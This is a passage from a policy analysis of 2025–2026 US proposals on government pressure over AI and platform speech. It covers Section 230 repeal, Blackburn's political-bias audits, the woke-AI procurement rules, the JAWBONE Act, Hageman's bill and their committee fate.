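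Repeal would probably make platforms remove more speech. A company that can be sued over users' posts has good reason to delete anything risky, including true accusations against powerful people. In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is Every Bit As Bad As You Would Expect*, Brown (2025) adopts the argument of Techdirt's Mike Masnick that the law is valuable mainly because it lets courts dismiss weak lawsuits quickly. Without it, a platform may have to pay for evidence-gathering and a trial even if it eventually wins. Brown was writing about Blackburn's December 2025 outline, which would have denied protection only to platforms that purposefully facilitated or solicited criminal content, so the argument is stronger against full repeal.

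Some people on the hard right also had doubts. The New American's *Trump, Blackburn Push to Federalize AI Control* points out that repeal would remove both of the law's protections, and calls it questionable that this would promote free speech. Even after repeal, conservatives whose posts a platform deleted might not win in court, because *Moody* treats moderation as an editorial choice that the First Amendment protects.

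Repeal might change little for chatbots, because Section 230 covers information that someone else provides and a chatbot composes its own answers. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that the law would not protect such content, though the Court has not decided the question.

The administration took a different approach in the framework. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that its earlier efforts against perceived bias tried to narrow Section 230, while the censorship section would protect private developers from regulation of speech. Using Section 230 as leverage is also somewhat awkward, because the plaintiffs in *Murthy* complained that Biden's spokespeople had talked of changing it while pressing platforms to remove posts. The Institute for Family Studies wants to use the threat of repeal to make the same companies negotiate, although through an open vote in Congress.

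### Yearly audits for political bias

The audits are in Title VIII of Blackburn's draft, headed "Bias Mitigation and Equity". Each year, the provider of a high-risk AI system would have to get an independent audit to detect "viewpoint discrimination or discrimination based on political affiliation". The provider would have to give the auditor access to its systems and relevant information, then send the FTC a report on the results within 180 days. The FTC would decide which systems are high-risk and write a standard ethics course that large AI companies would have to give their staff every year.

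Supporters think conservatives need this protection because they can't see how a model produces its answers. The Institute for Family Studies worries that hidden bias could threaten "republican self-governance" as people increasingly ask chatbots about voting and important personal decisions. Its evidence of bias comes mainly from MRC and another watchdog group, which accuse Google and other companies of using algorithms to help liberal politicians. In its *A3P Statement on the Introduction of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, the Article III Project more bluntly promises that the audits will stop Big Tech's "well-documented pattern of silencing conservatives".

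The evidence about chatbots is more mixed than this, since their political lean depends heavily on the question and on what the model knows about the user. But the supporters have a good point about independence, because AI companies currently choose their own test questions and often use their own models to grade the answers. An outside auditor with access to the complete product, including its standing instructions, could find things that customers and academics can't see.

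The draft might not require audits of the chatbots its supporters complain about. It defines a high-risk system by where people use it, and gives education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. A general chatbot that recommends a candidate would need an audit only if the FTC decided that it posed a significant risk to, for example, people's rights. Under Title VIII, the audit results go to the FTC and nobody has to publish them, although the institute says the bill requires companies to disclose ideological bias.

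Title VIII does not prohibit political bias either. A provider would violate it by skipping the audit, misleading the auditor or failing to report. If a provider met these obligations and the auditor found that its model favoured Democrats, the title would not require the provider to change the model.

The bill has broader support than its political audits do. Blackburn lists among its supporters record companies, film studios, songwriters and parents whose children died after online harm, most of whom have obvious reasons to want her provisions on copyright or child safety. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill as a rulebook that would build public trust in AI, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. The polls that the Institute for Family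 Studies cites show large majorities against preempting state AI laws and for putting children's safety ahead of the industry's growth, but they include no questions about political audits.

### Who would decide what counts as bias

Brown objected to the audits on the basis of Senator Blackburn's summary, before Blackburn had published the full text. She presumed that federal agencies would conduct the audits, which could let political appointees judge what counted as bias. She asked how long it would be before AI developers had to "tailor their systems" to produce politically favourable results, but acknowledged that limiting the audits to high-risk systems might reduce the effect.

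The March text meets part of this objection by requiring independent, non-government auditors. But the FTC would still choose which systems need audits, receive the results and enforce the rules. In July 2026 its two commissioners, both Trump appointees, proposed treating undisclosed ideological steering as deception. If they adopted that theory, they could use an unfavourable audit as evidence in a separate case under existing consumer law. A company would then have good reason to change whatever it expected the commissioners to dislike. Brown's fear is still reasonable, although the pressure would be less direct than she expected.

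The draft also doesn't define viewpoint discrimination or specify a test for it. It asks auditors for a "reasonable level of assurance", a phrase used in financial auditing. Accountants can give that assurance because they compare a company's books with published accounting rules, but no comparable rules exist for political neutrality.

Some audits would be straightforward. To check a hiring tool, an auditor could submit pairs of CVs that are identical except that one lists membership of the College Republicans and the other the College Democrats. If the Republican's CV consistently scored lower, people in both parties could recognise the problem.

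Suppose a school's essay-grading model gives a low mark to a well-written essay arguing that vaccines cause autism. One auditor might call that viewpoint discrimination, because an equally polished essay on the other side got a higher mark. Another might reply that a good essay needs good evidence. Congress could reduce such disagreements by limiting the audits to political affiliation, or by publishing the test cases and letting people challenge them.

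Companies would probably also challenge the audits in court. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which Elon Musk's company brought against California, a Democratic state, the Ninth Circuit held that the state probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. Through Blackburn's reports, a government agency would likewise learn how companies handle controversial speech, although her supporters could argue that a hiring tool's scores are conduct rather than opinion.

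Masnick saw a reversal in Blackburn's views. Techdirt's *Marsha Blackburn Bundles Every Bad Tech Bill Into One* contrasts her plans for moderation and bias audits with her remark from 14 years earlier that consumers had never "needed a federal bureaucrat to intervene". She could answer that the companies have since become far more powerful, which is a reason for oversight but not for assuming that the overseers will be neutral.

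### Writing the "woke AI" order into law

Title XVI would turn Trump's July 2025 order into a statute. Agencies could buy only large language models that met a version of the Unbiased AI Principles, and the budget office would have 120 days to issue new guidance. The text gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, restoring the phrase the budget office dropped from its December memo.

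A later president could not revoke the provision with another order, although that president's budget office could rewrite the guidance. Blackburn wrote that the provision would ensure AI platforms focus on "truth, not political propaganda", but it covers only models that agencies buy.

Blackburn's title on agency purchases differs most sharply from the redress clause in that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the United States. If an official misused the principles to demand a partisan answer, the vendor or user would have to rely on some other law.

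### The left's complaints about companies and double standards

The privacy group EPIC made the strongest accusation among critics on the left. Its *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026) says the section has the "guise" of a free-speech proposal but in practice "is meant to ensure that AI companies carry conservative viewpoints". EPIC based this accusation on the administration's "public stance against certain speech" and did not discuss the wording of either recommendation.

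The wording suggests the opposite, because an official who forced a company to carry conservative viewpoints for partisan reasons would violate the coercion clause. EPIC's two criticisms are also hard to reconcile, since a company that the government protects from political demands is freer to ignore conservatives. EPIC would have a stronger argument if it said that courts might accept the administration's view that its own demands are neutral and therefore outside the clause.

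The charge that the framework protects companies is better supported. The coercion clause would directly protect technology providers, and EPIC correctly notes that the framework lacks general privacy protections. But the redress clause is written for "Americans", and a strong version could help users a company has silenced at an agency's request.

In *Trump's AI Policy Framework Leaves Most Vulnerable Exposed* (2026), Sydney Saubestre, an analyst at New America's Open Technology Institute, called political pressure on AI companies "a legitimate concern" but argued that the government can't oppose such pressure while ordering AI systems to eliminate ideological bias. Trump signed that order in July 2025, and it covers federal purchases, but the article dates it to 2026 and makes it sound like a command to the whole industry. The White House could therefore reply, as Trump said in the order,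 that it was only choosing what to buy.

Techdirt's *Trump's Two-Faced AI Policy* makes a similar charge, but not really from the left. Andy Jung, who wrote it, is a lawyer at TechFreedom, a think tank that describes itself as nonpartisan and shares the free-market groups' dislike of heavy regulation. Jung accepts that the coercion clause fits a light-touch policy but objects that the administration's actions contradict it. Jung concludes that "abusing the government procurement process" is the opposite of light-touch regulation.

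Jung's main example is Anthropic, but another example in the article fits the clause better. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department not to use models that incorporate "ideological 'tuning'". Tuning shapes what a model writes, so a demand to remove it concerns content more directly than the two limits in Anthropic's contract did. A company would still have to show that the department had coerced it and had its own ideological motive.

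### Groups that left the section alone

Much of the opposition concerned other parts of the framework. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the framework "hollow" except for its attempt to override state laws, in the group's *Trump Releases 'Disgraceful' AI Framework to Serve Big Tech*. Winters (2026), in the Consumer Federation of America's *Quick React*, likewise saw the framework as protecting Big Tech's profits throughout. Neither discussed the limits on federal officials.

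Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs his party's AI commission, also focused on preemption. According to Cooper and colleagues, he called the framework a "half-measure" and was willing to replace state laws only with a comprehensive federal standard.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology are not known to have commented on the censorship section. The ACLU later attacked a House draft for blocking state laws, including protections against discrimination, and in July 2025 it had accused the administration of pushing "a political agenda" in its AI Action Plan. The other two groups have opposed government pressure over AI outputs elsewhere, so their silence isn't good evidence that they disliked the proposal. A nonbinding request to Congress may have seemed less urgent than the threat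 to state laws.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights thought the press had focused too much on deregulation. Its *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026) counts five of the framework's seven sections as calls for new federal action, giving child safety, fraud, intellectual property licensing, workforce training and energy as examples. It doesn't mention censorship, although that section also asks for new federal law, to regulate the government. The center worried most that the framework has no plan for the gravest risks from advanced models, such as help with biological weapons.

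### Text, motive and likely effect

Some of these disagreements are about what the section says, and others are about why the White House wrote it or what would happen if Congress adopted it. News reports also blurred the text. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026), for instance, summarised the proposal as a ban on "government intervention in AI content". The main readings compare with the text as follows:

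| Reading | Kind of claim | Support in the text |
|---|---|---|
| It limits officials' power over AI companies (Reason, Ball) | Text | Strong, in both recommendations |
| It commits the White House to protecting conservatives (Institute for Family Studies) | Text | None specific to conservatives |
| It bans government intervention in AI content (Bloomberg Government) | Text | Partial: the ban covers only ideologically motivated coercion |
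| It is meant to make companies carry conservative views (EPIC) | Motive | None; the coercion clause would forbid officials to force this |
| The administration doesn't follow its own principle (Techdirt, Saubestre) | Conduct | The text supplies the principle; the evidence is in other policies |
| It would benefit companies more than the public (EPIC) | Effect | Partial: the result depends on how Congress writes the redress clause |

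The White House's motive is harder to establish than the meaning of its words. To argue that it wanted to force chatbots to the right, EPIC could point to the section's origin in the Action Plan, which also attacked "social engineering agendas", and to Sacks's talk of protecting people "from AI censorship". But a statute based on the recommendations would apply first to Trump's own officials, so a White House with that aim would have little reason to request one unless it expected Congress to do nothing or courts to treat its demands as neutral. Both expectations would have been plausible in March 2026. Trump's officials may also have sincerely objected to what Biden's officials did without recognising that they were doing the same.

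Cooper and colleagues warn AI developers that the section signals scepticism of moderation that looks ideologically motivated, and point out that it provides no objective baseline for neutrality. The recommendations don't require companies to be neutral, so they don't need a baseline for judging a chatbot's answers. But a court would need some way to recognise an official's "ideological agenda", so the lawyers' criticism is sound on that point.

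Davis Wright Tremaine raises the possibility that AI companies will limit political speech to avoid answers the administration would regard as too woke. None of the advocates addressed this. A company that does so without receiving a threat or even a request has not been coerced in the usual sense, and its users would struggle to identify any agency effort for which they could seek redress.

Blackburn's audits could add to that caution, because companies would know that the FTC was going to read the results.

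## The bills that followed

On 11 June 2026, less than three months after the White House published the framework, members of Congress introduced two bills that would let people sue federal officials for pressuring AI companies. Senators Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the Justice Against Weaponized Bureaucratic Overreach to Networked Expression (JAWBONE) Act, which covers broadcasters and online services as well as AI. Representative Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Preventing AI Censorship Act, which covers only AI.

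Cruz and Wyden named different offenders. In the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*, Cruz accused the Biden administration of using the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to get platforms to silence people who spoke out about vaccine mandates and election fraud. Wyden said the "most blatant example" was Trump threatening cable companies over late-night shows.

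### How the JAWBONE Act defines coercion

The *JAWBONE Act*, as Senators Cruz and Wyden introduced it, would make it illegal for a federal agency, officer or employee to coerce an AI company into changing what its system writes. Coercion means taking "a harmful, hostile, or unfavorable action", threatening one, or implying that one is possible. The ban also covers attempts, so an official could break the law even if the company refused.

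A court deciding whether an official had coerced a company would consider at least eight things:

- the wording and tone of the official's message
- whether the federal government has regulatory or enforcement power over the company
- whether the message referred to bad consequences
- whether the official sent it privately or made it public
- whether it included a disclaimer that it had no legal force
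- whether it offered facts that could help the company decide
- whether its purpose was to help the company comply with existing law
- whether it led the company to act against its own policies

The first three come from *Vullo*. The sponsors left out the other factor the Supreme Court approved there, whether the recipient perceived a threat. They also did not specify which way the new factors count. For example, an official who makes a demand in private may have something to hide, but a threat can also be public, like the one Brendan Carr made about Jimmy Kimmel on a podcast.

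The definition fits the Democrats' complaints better than Cruz's. A court could easily find coercion in Carr's remarks. The cybersecurity agency usually told platforms that it would take no action regardless of what they decided, which is close to the disclaimer in the fifth factor. A better example for Cruz would be the White House official who told Facebook in 2021 that the administration was "considering our options".

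The bill might not apply to Trump himself, however. It borrows a definition of "agency" that includes the Executive Office of the President, so it would cover White House staff. But it doesn't name the president, so under *Franklin v. Massachusetts* a court might allow a suit against an official who carried out Trump's threat but not against Trump for making it.

The definition also fits awkwardly when the government is a customer, because the second factor covers power to regulate or prosecute but not power to buy. A court could still treat the loss of a contract as an "unfavorable action", since the list is not exhaustive. The definition would less easily cover an official who offered a company a new contract in exchange for friendlier answers, because the company would lose nothing it already had by refusing.

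### What counts as a change to content

The bill calls the change an official wants a "content action." For an AI system, this means "adding, altering, or removing information" that the system generates or provides, or limiting someone's use of the system. The term therefore covers demands to add a particular statement as well as demands to remove an answer.

Unlike the framework's coercion clause, the bill applies whether or not the official had a partisan or ideological agenda. An official who threatens a chatbot company over its vaccine answers would be liable even if the motive was to protect public health. This avoids the hardest question in the White House's wording and makes the bill considerably stronger than the White House requested.

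The bill's definition of "information" is weaker. It covers only lawful expression that the First Amendment protects, so a plaintiff would have to show that a chatbot's answer qualifies. Judge Conway was "not prepared" to accept that in the Character.AI case. A court that shared her doubts could dismiss a claim about a chatbot even if an official had openly threatened the company. The sponsors seem to have anticipated the problem, because their introductory findings state that AI providers "have a right to independent editorial judgement". But courts interpret the Constitution themselves and don't have to accept that finding. Congress could solve the problem by protecting any lawful output, whether or not it counts as speech under the First Amendment.

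The definition for AI systems, unlike the one for social networks, does not include changes to moderation policies. The bill therefore might not cover a demand that an AI company rewrite its usage policy, if the demand didn't affect the model's answers. The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its two contract limits was of this kind, so the bill would probably have given the company little help in that dispute.

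### Filling the gaps left by *Murthy*

The *Murthy* plaintiffs wanted an injunction, so they had to show that future censorship was likely. The JAWBONE Act would let a "person aggrieved" sue federal officials, whom Section 1983 does not cover, for compensation for past harm, a court order and legal costs. An official's departure from office would not end the case. The bill forbids punitive damages.

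The ban on attempts also addresses the problem of proving that the pressure worked. R Street, a free-market think tank, says the ban "answers the causation problem that has sunk so many plaintiffs". That is true for a company, which could sue over a threat that cost it money even if it did not comply, but less so for users, who would still lack standing if the company ignored the threat.

If the company gave in, a user would still have to connect the threat to a particular answer. The bill would help by allowing limited discovery when the government asks a judge to dismiss a case early. The judge could refuse the request for discovery or give the plaintiff 30 days to gather evidence for a response, with another 30 for good cause. That isn't long to trace a change through a model's training, filters and standing instructions, and the Missouri plaintiffs failed even with much more discovery.

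A user who won in court might still recover very little, because a slanted answer about tax policy rarely costs anyone money and the bill sets no minimum award. The provision on legal costs would matter more to that user than the damages. State attorneys general could also sue on behalf of their residents and combine many small injuries in one case.

R Street objects to this last power because attorneys general are elected and increasingly partisan. It expects those in each party to target the other party's appointees. The objection is reasonable, although attorneys general, unlike most users, have the staff to investigate a secret pressure campaign. The provision might not survive in court. The Supreme Court has long limited states' power to sue the federal government on their residents' behalf, and it is unclear how far Congress can lift that limit.

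The Justice Department would have to defend any official who asked, and the federal government would usually pay the award. An official who acted in a "willful and wanton manner" would pay the award personally and reimburse the government for the defence. This would protect a junior employee who misjudges the tone of an email, but most officials who break the law would lose no money.

The bill would also bar officials from claiming immunity on the ground that they believed the speech was unprotected. But it does not expressly abolish qualified immunity, so an official might still use the defence that protected Maria Vullo. Plaintiffs could avoid that defence by suing the agency, as the bill allows, because agencies do not have qualified immunity.

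### A public log of requests

People cannot sue over pressure they never find out about, so the JAWBONE Act would require agencies to report what their staff tell AI companies, platforms and broadcasters about the expression these companies carry or produce. The reporting duty would cover polite requests as well as the coercion that the bill bans.

At least every 120 days, agencies would send these communications to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. The office would publish a searchable summary of each one and identify every request for a content action, "whether implied or express". It could remove material that the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold, but the leaders of two congressional committees would see the full record. AI companies could file complaints through the same website, and each agency's inspector general would check every two years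 whether the agency was reporting properly.

In *A New Bill Takes Aim at Government Pressure*, an analysis for EFF, McKinney (2026) describes the log as covering messages about users' expression. The bill's wording also covers expression "from" an AI system, so the log would include requests to change a chatbot's own answers.

A log like this could have saved the *Murthy* plaintiffs months of work. It would cover only messages from officials to companies, though, so the public would not see the companies' replies or learn whether the messages changed anything. Agencies would find the messages through "reasonable efforts", including employees' self-reports, and an official who knowingly makes a threat is unlikely to report it. A White House office would run the log, and its director, Michael Kratsios, is one of the framework's two drafters.

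### The committee vote

The Commerce Committee approved the bill 18–10 on 16 September, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict 'jawboning' advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). Three Democrats voted with the Republicans: Brian Schatz of Hawaii, Jacky Rosen of Nevada and Ed Markey of Massachusetts, who had called Trump's order on woke AI unconstitutional.

In the same vote, the committee adopted Cruz's substitute, a revised version of the bill. The original exempted officials investigating or enforcing federal or state law, but the substitute kept the exemption only for federal law. Under that change, a federal official could no longer justify a threat to an AI company by citing, say, Minnesota's ban on AI-made nude images.

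Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said she supported a remedy for people whose speech the government had limited. But she offered an amendment that would have removed the log and communications with AI providers from the bill, and required a judge to find that any consent decree was in the public interest. The committee rejected it 15–13. That matches the committee's party split, so Schatz, Rosen and Markey apparently backed the amendment before voting for the bill without it.

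The part about consent decrees deserved more attention than it got. The JAWBONE Act would make friendly settlements like the one in the Missouri case more tempting, because an administration could use public money to compensate its allies for what earlier officials had done. A judge required to consider the public interest could at least ask whether anyone had defended the other side.

### Asking a company to stop explaining uranium enrichment

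Cantwell's main argument was about safety. She described an Energy Department employee who asks a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. She said the request would be a content action "with no existing federal law behind it", so it could be illegal and someone could sue the employee. Cruz disagreed with her reading but promised to work with her on how the bill treats AI.

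Cantwell is probably wrong about a simple request. The bill prohibits coercion, and an employee who only asks has not taken or threatened a hostile action. Several factors would help the employee, particularly if the message explained the danger and said the company was free to refuse. The employee would not need an exception, because the prohibition would not apply.

The answer changes if the employee adds that the department will remember the decision when the company's contract comes up for renewal, because that implies an unfavourable action. A court would then have to decide whether the model's explanation was protected speech, which depends on how detailed the explanation was.

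Cantwell went too far when she said that no federal law supported the request. If a chatbot's answers are speech at all, the First Amendment almost certainly protects an explanation, found in any encyclopedia, of how centrifuges spin uranium gas to separate a lighter form of the metal from a heavier one. It probably does not protect secret centrifuge designs. The Atomic Energy Act restricts secret data on producing nuclear material, even when private citizens work it out for themselves. In 1979 a federal judge relied on that law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, though the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The Energy Department also controls the export of enrichment technology.

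Her point is much stronger for answers between these extremes. Suppose a model collects hundreds of published details, none of them secret, and turns them into a workable plan for a small enrichment plant. No statute clearly forbids this, and a court might well find the answer protected unless the company meant to help a particular crime. An official who threatened the company to get the plan removed could lose a lawsuit despite having an excellent reason. The exception for enforcing federal law would not help the official, because there would be no law to enforce. The government would also have to prove that an exception applied.

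But the First Amendment already forbids officials to use threats to suppress protected speech, including speech about uranium, and the JAWBONE Act would mainly add consequences for violations. Officials might still become more cautious than the law requires, since few can predict how a judge will read the tone of a message. Cantwell's office warned in a press release carried by Targeted News Service that the bill "could chill federal government expert contact with AI companies" over catastrophic risks.

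The log could discourage officials more than the lawsuits would. It would cover friendly requests as well as threats, and a public summary could reveal which company's model was explaining enrichment. The bill excludes classified information and allows some redactions, but those exceptions might not cover an unclassified warning about a newly discovered weakness. Congress could fix this by delaying publication until the company had dealt with the danger.

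These informal contacts matter because the government has few binding rules for advanced AI. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI executives signed a safety accord with Trump on 29 September, while binding safeguards stalled in Congress. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that in October Cantwell released principles for a federal AI law that would give the government a role in testing models. If Congress passed such a law, officials enforcing it could rely on the exception, and much of the objection would no longer apply.

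Cruz opposes a general safety exception. He told the committee that officials should not be able to remove disfavoured opinions under a "phony pretense of safety or national security". Officials have cited both to justify suppressing speech about Covid-19 and immigration enforcement. A narrow exception for instructions on making weapons that could kill large numbers of people would address most of Cantwell's concern, and officials would find it hard to use against a complaint about vaccines.

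### Contract terms and the public product

Another exception in the JAWBONE Act allows officials to give an AI company directions "directly relating to the official use" of its system by the government. This largely resolves the procurement question the framework left open.

Suppose the Energy Department buys a chatbot for its staff and concludes that the chatbot systematically favours one side of the debate over nuclear power. The department invokes its clause on the Unbiased AI Principles, orders the vendor to adjust the model and threatens to withhold payment. Without the exception, this could well be coercion to alter content, but the exception probably makes the order legal, even if the official who gave it had an obvious political agenda.

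A vendor could still argue that the department may give the order but may not threaten a penalty for ignoring it. The exception for warrants covers "an action or threat to take action", but the one for official use mentions only "directions". Courts would probably reject this argument because it would leave the department unable to enforce its contract. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words about ordinary contract remedies.

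If the same official tells the vendor that the department will cancel its contract unless the company changes the chatbot it sells to the public, the exception doesn't apply, because that chatbot is not in official use. The threat would be illegal if the answers at issue were protected speech, even if the official claimed to be fighting bias. The bill is clearer on this point than the framework is.

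The distinction is less clear if the vendor obeys an order about the department's chatbot by retraining the model that serves all its customers. The order would still relate directly to official use, but the public would also get different answers. A user who sued would need evidence that the official had wanted that result. Officials could avoid most disputes by stating in writing that a correction applies only to the government's version.

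An agency might also refuse to buy from a developer because of how the developer's public chatbot behaves, and the wording of the 2025 Action Plan could encourage this. The exception would not protect an agency that used the refusal to pressure the developer into changing its public product. An agency would not need the exception if it merely preferred another supplier, because that isn't coercion.

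The log leaves out communications that fall within an exception, so the public would not see what agencies told vendors to change in the government's own chatbots. Agencies would initially decide which messages qualified for an exception.

### Hageman's broader ban

Rep. Harriet Hageman based her Preventing AI Censorship Act on her First Amendment Accountability Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 162*, 2025), which would let people sue federal employees for violating their First Amendment rights. In *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026), she cites the framework's two recommendations and says the new bill "directly implements both".

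The bill goes well beyond the framework's recommendations. It would let an American citizen sue a federal employee who tried to "coerce, compel, direct, induce, or encourage" an AI company to suppress or alter output because of the viewpoint it expresses. The framework's coercion clause does not cover encouragement, which is ordinarily legal.

Grok has given answers promoting Holocaust denial, a viewpoint that American law permits. If a federal historian wrote to xAI suggesting that it correct those answers, Hageman's bill would let anyone who could show an injury sue the historian. The JAWBONE Act would protect the historian unless the letter contained a threat. According to the Act's findings, the public has an interest in hearing what its government thinks, which is a good reason not to punish officials for persuasion.

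Hageman's bill is better adapted to AI in other ways. It specifically covers changes to training data and model weights, and it bars officials from helping to collect users' prompts in order to spy on them or punish them for lawful expression. The JAWBONE Act has nothing comparable on surveillance. Hageman's bill would therefore offer more to someone who worries that the government is reading their questions to a chatbot, provided they could find out it was happening.

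R Street supports both bills but wants Hageman to add a public log and find Democratic cosponsors. It believes disclosure would expose improper pressure without anyone having to sue. It prefers her bill in one respect, because state attorneys general could not bring cases under it.

Her bill also seems to conflict with another she introduced in September 2025. *H.R. 5315* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would forbid agencies to buy language models that don't follow the Unbiased AI Principles. An employee who enforced it might tell a vendor to make its model less favourable to DEI. The administration itself calls DEI an ideology, so the employee would be directing an AI company to alter output based on ideology. Hageman's announcement of her AI bill mentions no exception for official use, and it cites Trump's order on woke AI as evidence that the bill is needed.

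### Schmitt's bill and a proposed study

Senator Eric Schmitt, who started the Missouri case, wants to pressure the companies instead. His bill would remove a social media platform's Section 230 protection if the platform made content decisions based on communications from the government. The bill has exceptions for legitimate law enforcement and national security, according to Roll Call. Cruz promised to include it in the committee's next voting session.

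Schmitt's approach would give platforms a strong reason to resist officials, and it would not depend on users discovering the pressure in time to sue the government. But it would punish the company that gave in to a threat rather than the official who made it. It would also apply when officials used persuasion without threats. If a health official emailed a platform to point out that a post recommended a lethal dose of a medicine, the platform might risk its legal protection by acting on the warning. A platform that had already decided to remove the post would have to prove that the email had not influenced it.

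The bill would have little effect on chatbots, because Section 230 may not cover what they write and Schmitt is targeting social media. The bill also makes an exception for national security, a kind of justification that Cruz called a phony pretense.

The draft Great American AI Act, a proposal for national AI rules, is more modest and calls for a study of jawboning. The study could establish how often officials contact AI companies and what they ask for, which the public does not know. It would not prohibit jawboning or help anyone already harmed by it.

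### Who supports the bills

The JAWBONE Act has unusually wide support. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for the JAWBONE Act* includes endorsements from the ACLU, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University and the Center for Democracy and Technology alongside Americans for Tax Reform and Americans for Prosperity. The ACLU mentioned AI providers in its endorsement.

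The bill's supporters disagree about who is to blame. The Internet Accountability Project, a conservative group, accused "Deep State bureaucrats" of conspiring with technology companies to silence conservatives. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, blamed administrations of both parties. Neil Chilson, the former Federal Trade Commission technologist, also backed the bill and argued that the First Amendment protects what users hear from AI as well as what they say.

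Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt's *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning* (2026) that some of the bill's premises were "silly and nonsensical" but that the law itself was "not bad". NetChoice, whose members would gain a right to sue, welcomed the committee's vote.

The Knight First Amendment Institute gave the best reply to Cantwell in *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026). The institute argued that officials must remain free to share information and respond to emergencies, and that the bill preserves this freedom by targeting coercion. This convincingly explains when an official would be liable, but it does not address the log, which applies to requests that nobody considers coercive.

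The White House is not known to have endorsed the JAWBONE Act or Hageman's bill, although both would carry out much of what it asked Congress to do.

### The June offer on state laws

In June 2026, while these bills were at an early stage, the White House offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and federal age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws. None of those three proposals would stop a federal official from pressuring an AI company, and free-speech groups oppose them because they could lead companies to restrict lawful speech.

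The Kids Online Safety Act, as senators introduced it in 2025, would require platforms to take reasonable care that their design features don't contribute to harms such as eating disorders and depression among minors. Opponents fear that a platform would hide useful material about those subjects because hiding it is cheaper than defending a lawsuit. Supporters can point to a clause that bars the government from enforcing this duty based on users' viewpoints, but a cautious company might remove the material without waiting for the government to act.

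Age verification raises the same concern about adults' anonymity that NetChoice had voiced about the framework. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornography sites. It did not decide whether a government could require them for a general chatbot, which people use for homework and recipes as well as for questions they would rather ask anonymously.

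Laws like these would also widen an exception in the JAWBONE Act. The act lets an official threaten a company while enforcing federal law, as long as the action doesn't violate the First Amendment. Each new federal duty concerning online content would therefore give officials another lawful reason to make demands. If Congress passed the JAWBONE Act together with the laws in the White House's offer, officials could end up with more influence over chatbots than they have now.

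In August, the Senate Commerce Committee advanced part of the package, approving an amended Kids Online Safety Act by voice vote, along with bills on chatbots and AI toys, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Congress is not known to have passed a block on state AI laws in return.

### What happens on 3 January

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026:

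| Bill | Main effect | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
| JAWBONE Act (S. 4749) | Lets people sue over coercion; creates a public log | Commerce Committee approved it on 16 September |
| Preventing AI Censorship Act (H.R. 9279) | Lets citizens sue employees who even encourage viewpoint-based changes | Went to the House Judiciary Committee on 11 June |
| Schmitt's Section 230 bill | Removes protection from platforms that act on government messages | Cruz promised a committee vote |
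| Great American AI Act | Calls for a study of jawboning, among many other provisions | Draft |
| H.R. 5315 | Writes the Unbiased AI Principles into purchasing law | Went to the House Oversight Committee in September 2025 |
| Kids Online Safety Act (S. 1748) | Places duties on platforms to protect minors | Commerce Committee approved it in August |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. A sponsor can introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and committees have to vote on it again. The JAWBONE Act would therefore lose its committee approval. Hageman's bill would lose less because it has made little progress.

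The JAWBONE Act still needed votes in the full Senate and the House, and Trump's signature. The Senate can pass a bill quickly if no senator objects, but ten members of the Commerce Committee had already voted against this one. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills by objecting, Lau and colleagues reported. The sponsors' best chance before January was probably to attach their text to a larger bill that Congress had to pass, such as the annual defence bill.

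Cruz's and Wyden's Senate terms run beyond January, so they can try again. Hageman ran for the Senate in 2026 instead of seeking reelection, so someone else would have to reintroduce her bill in the House.
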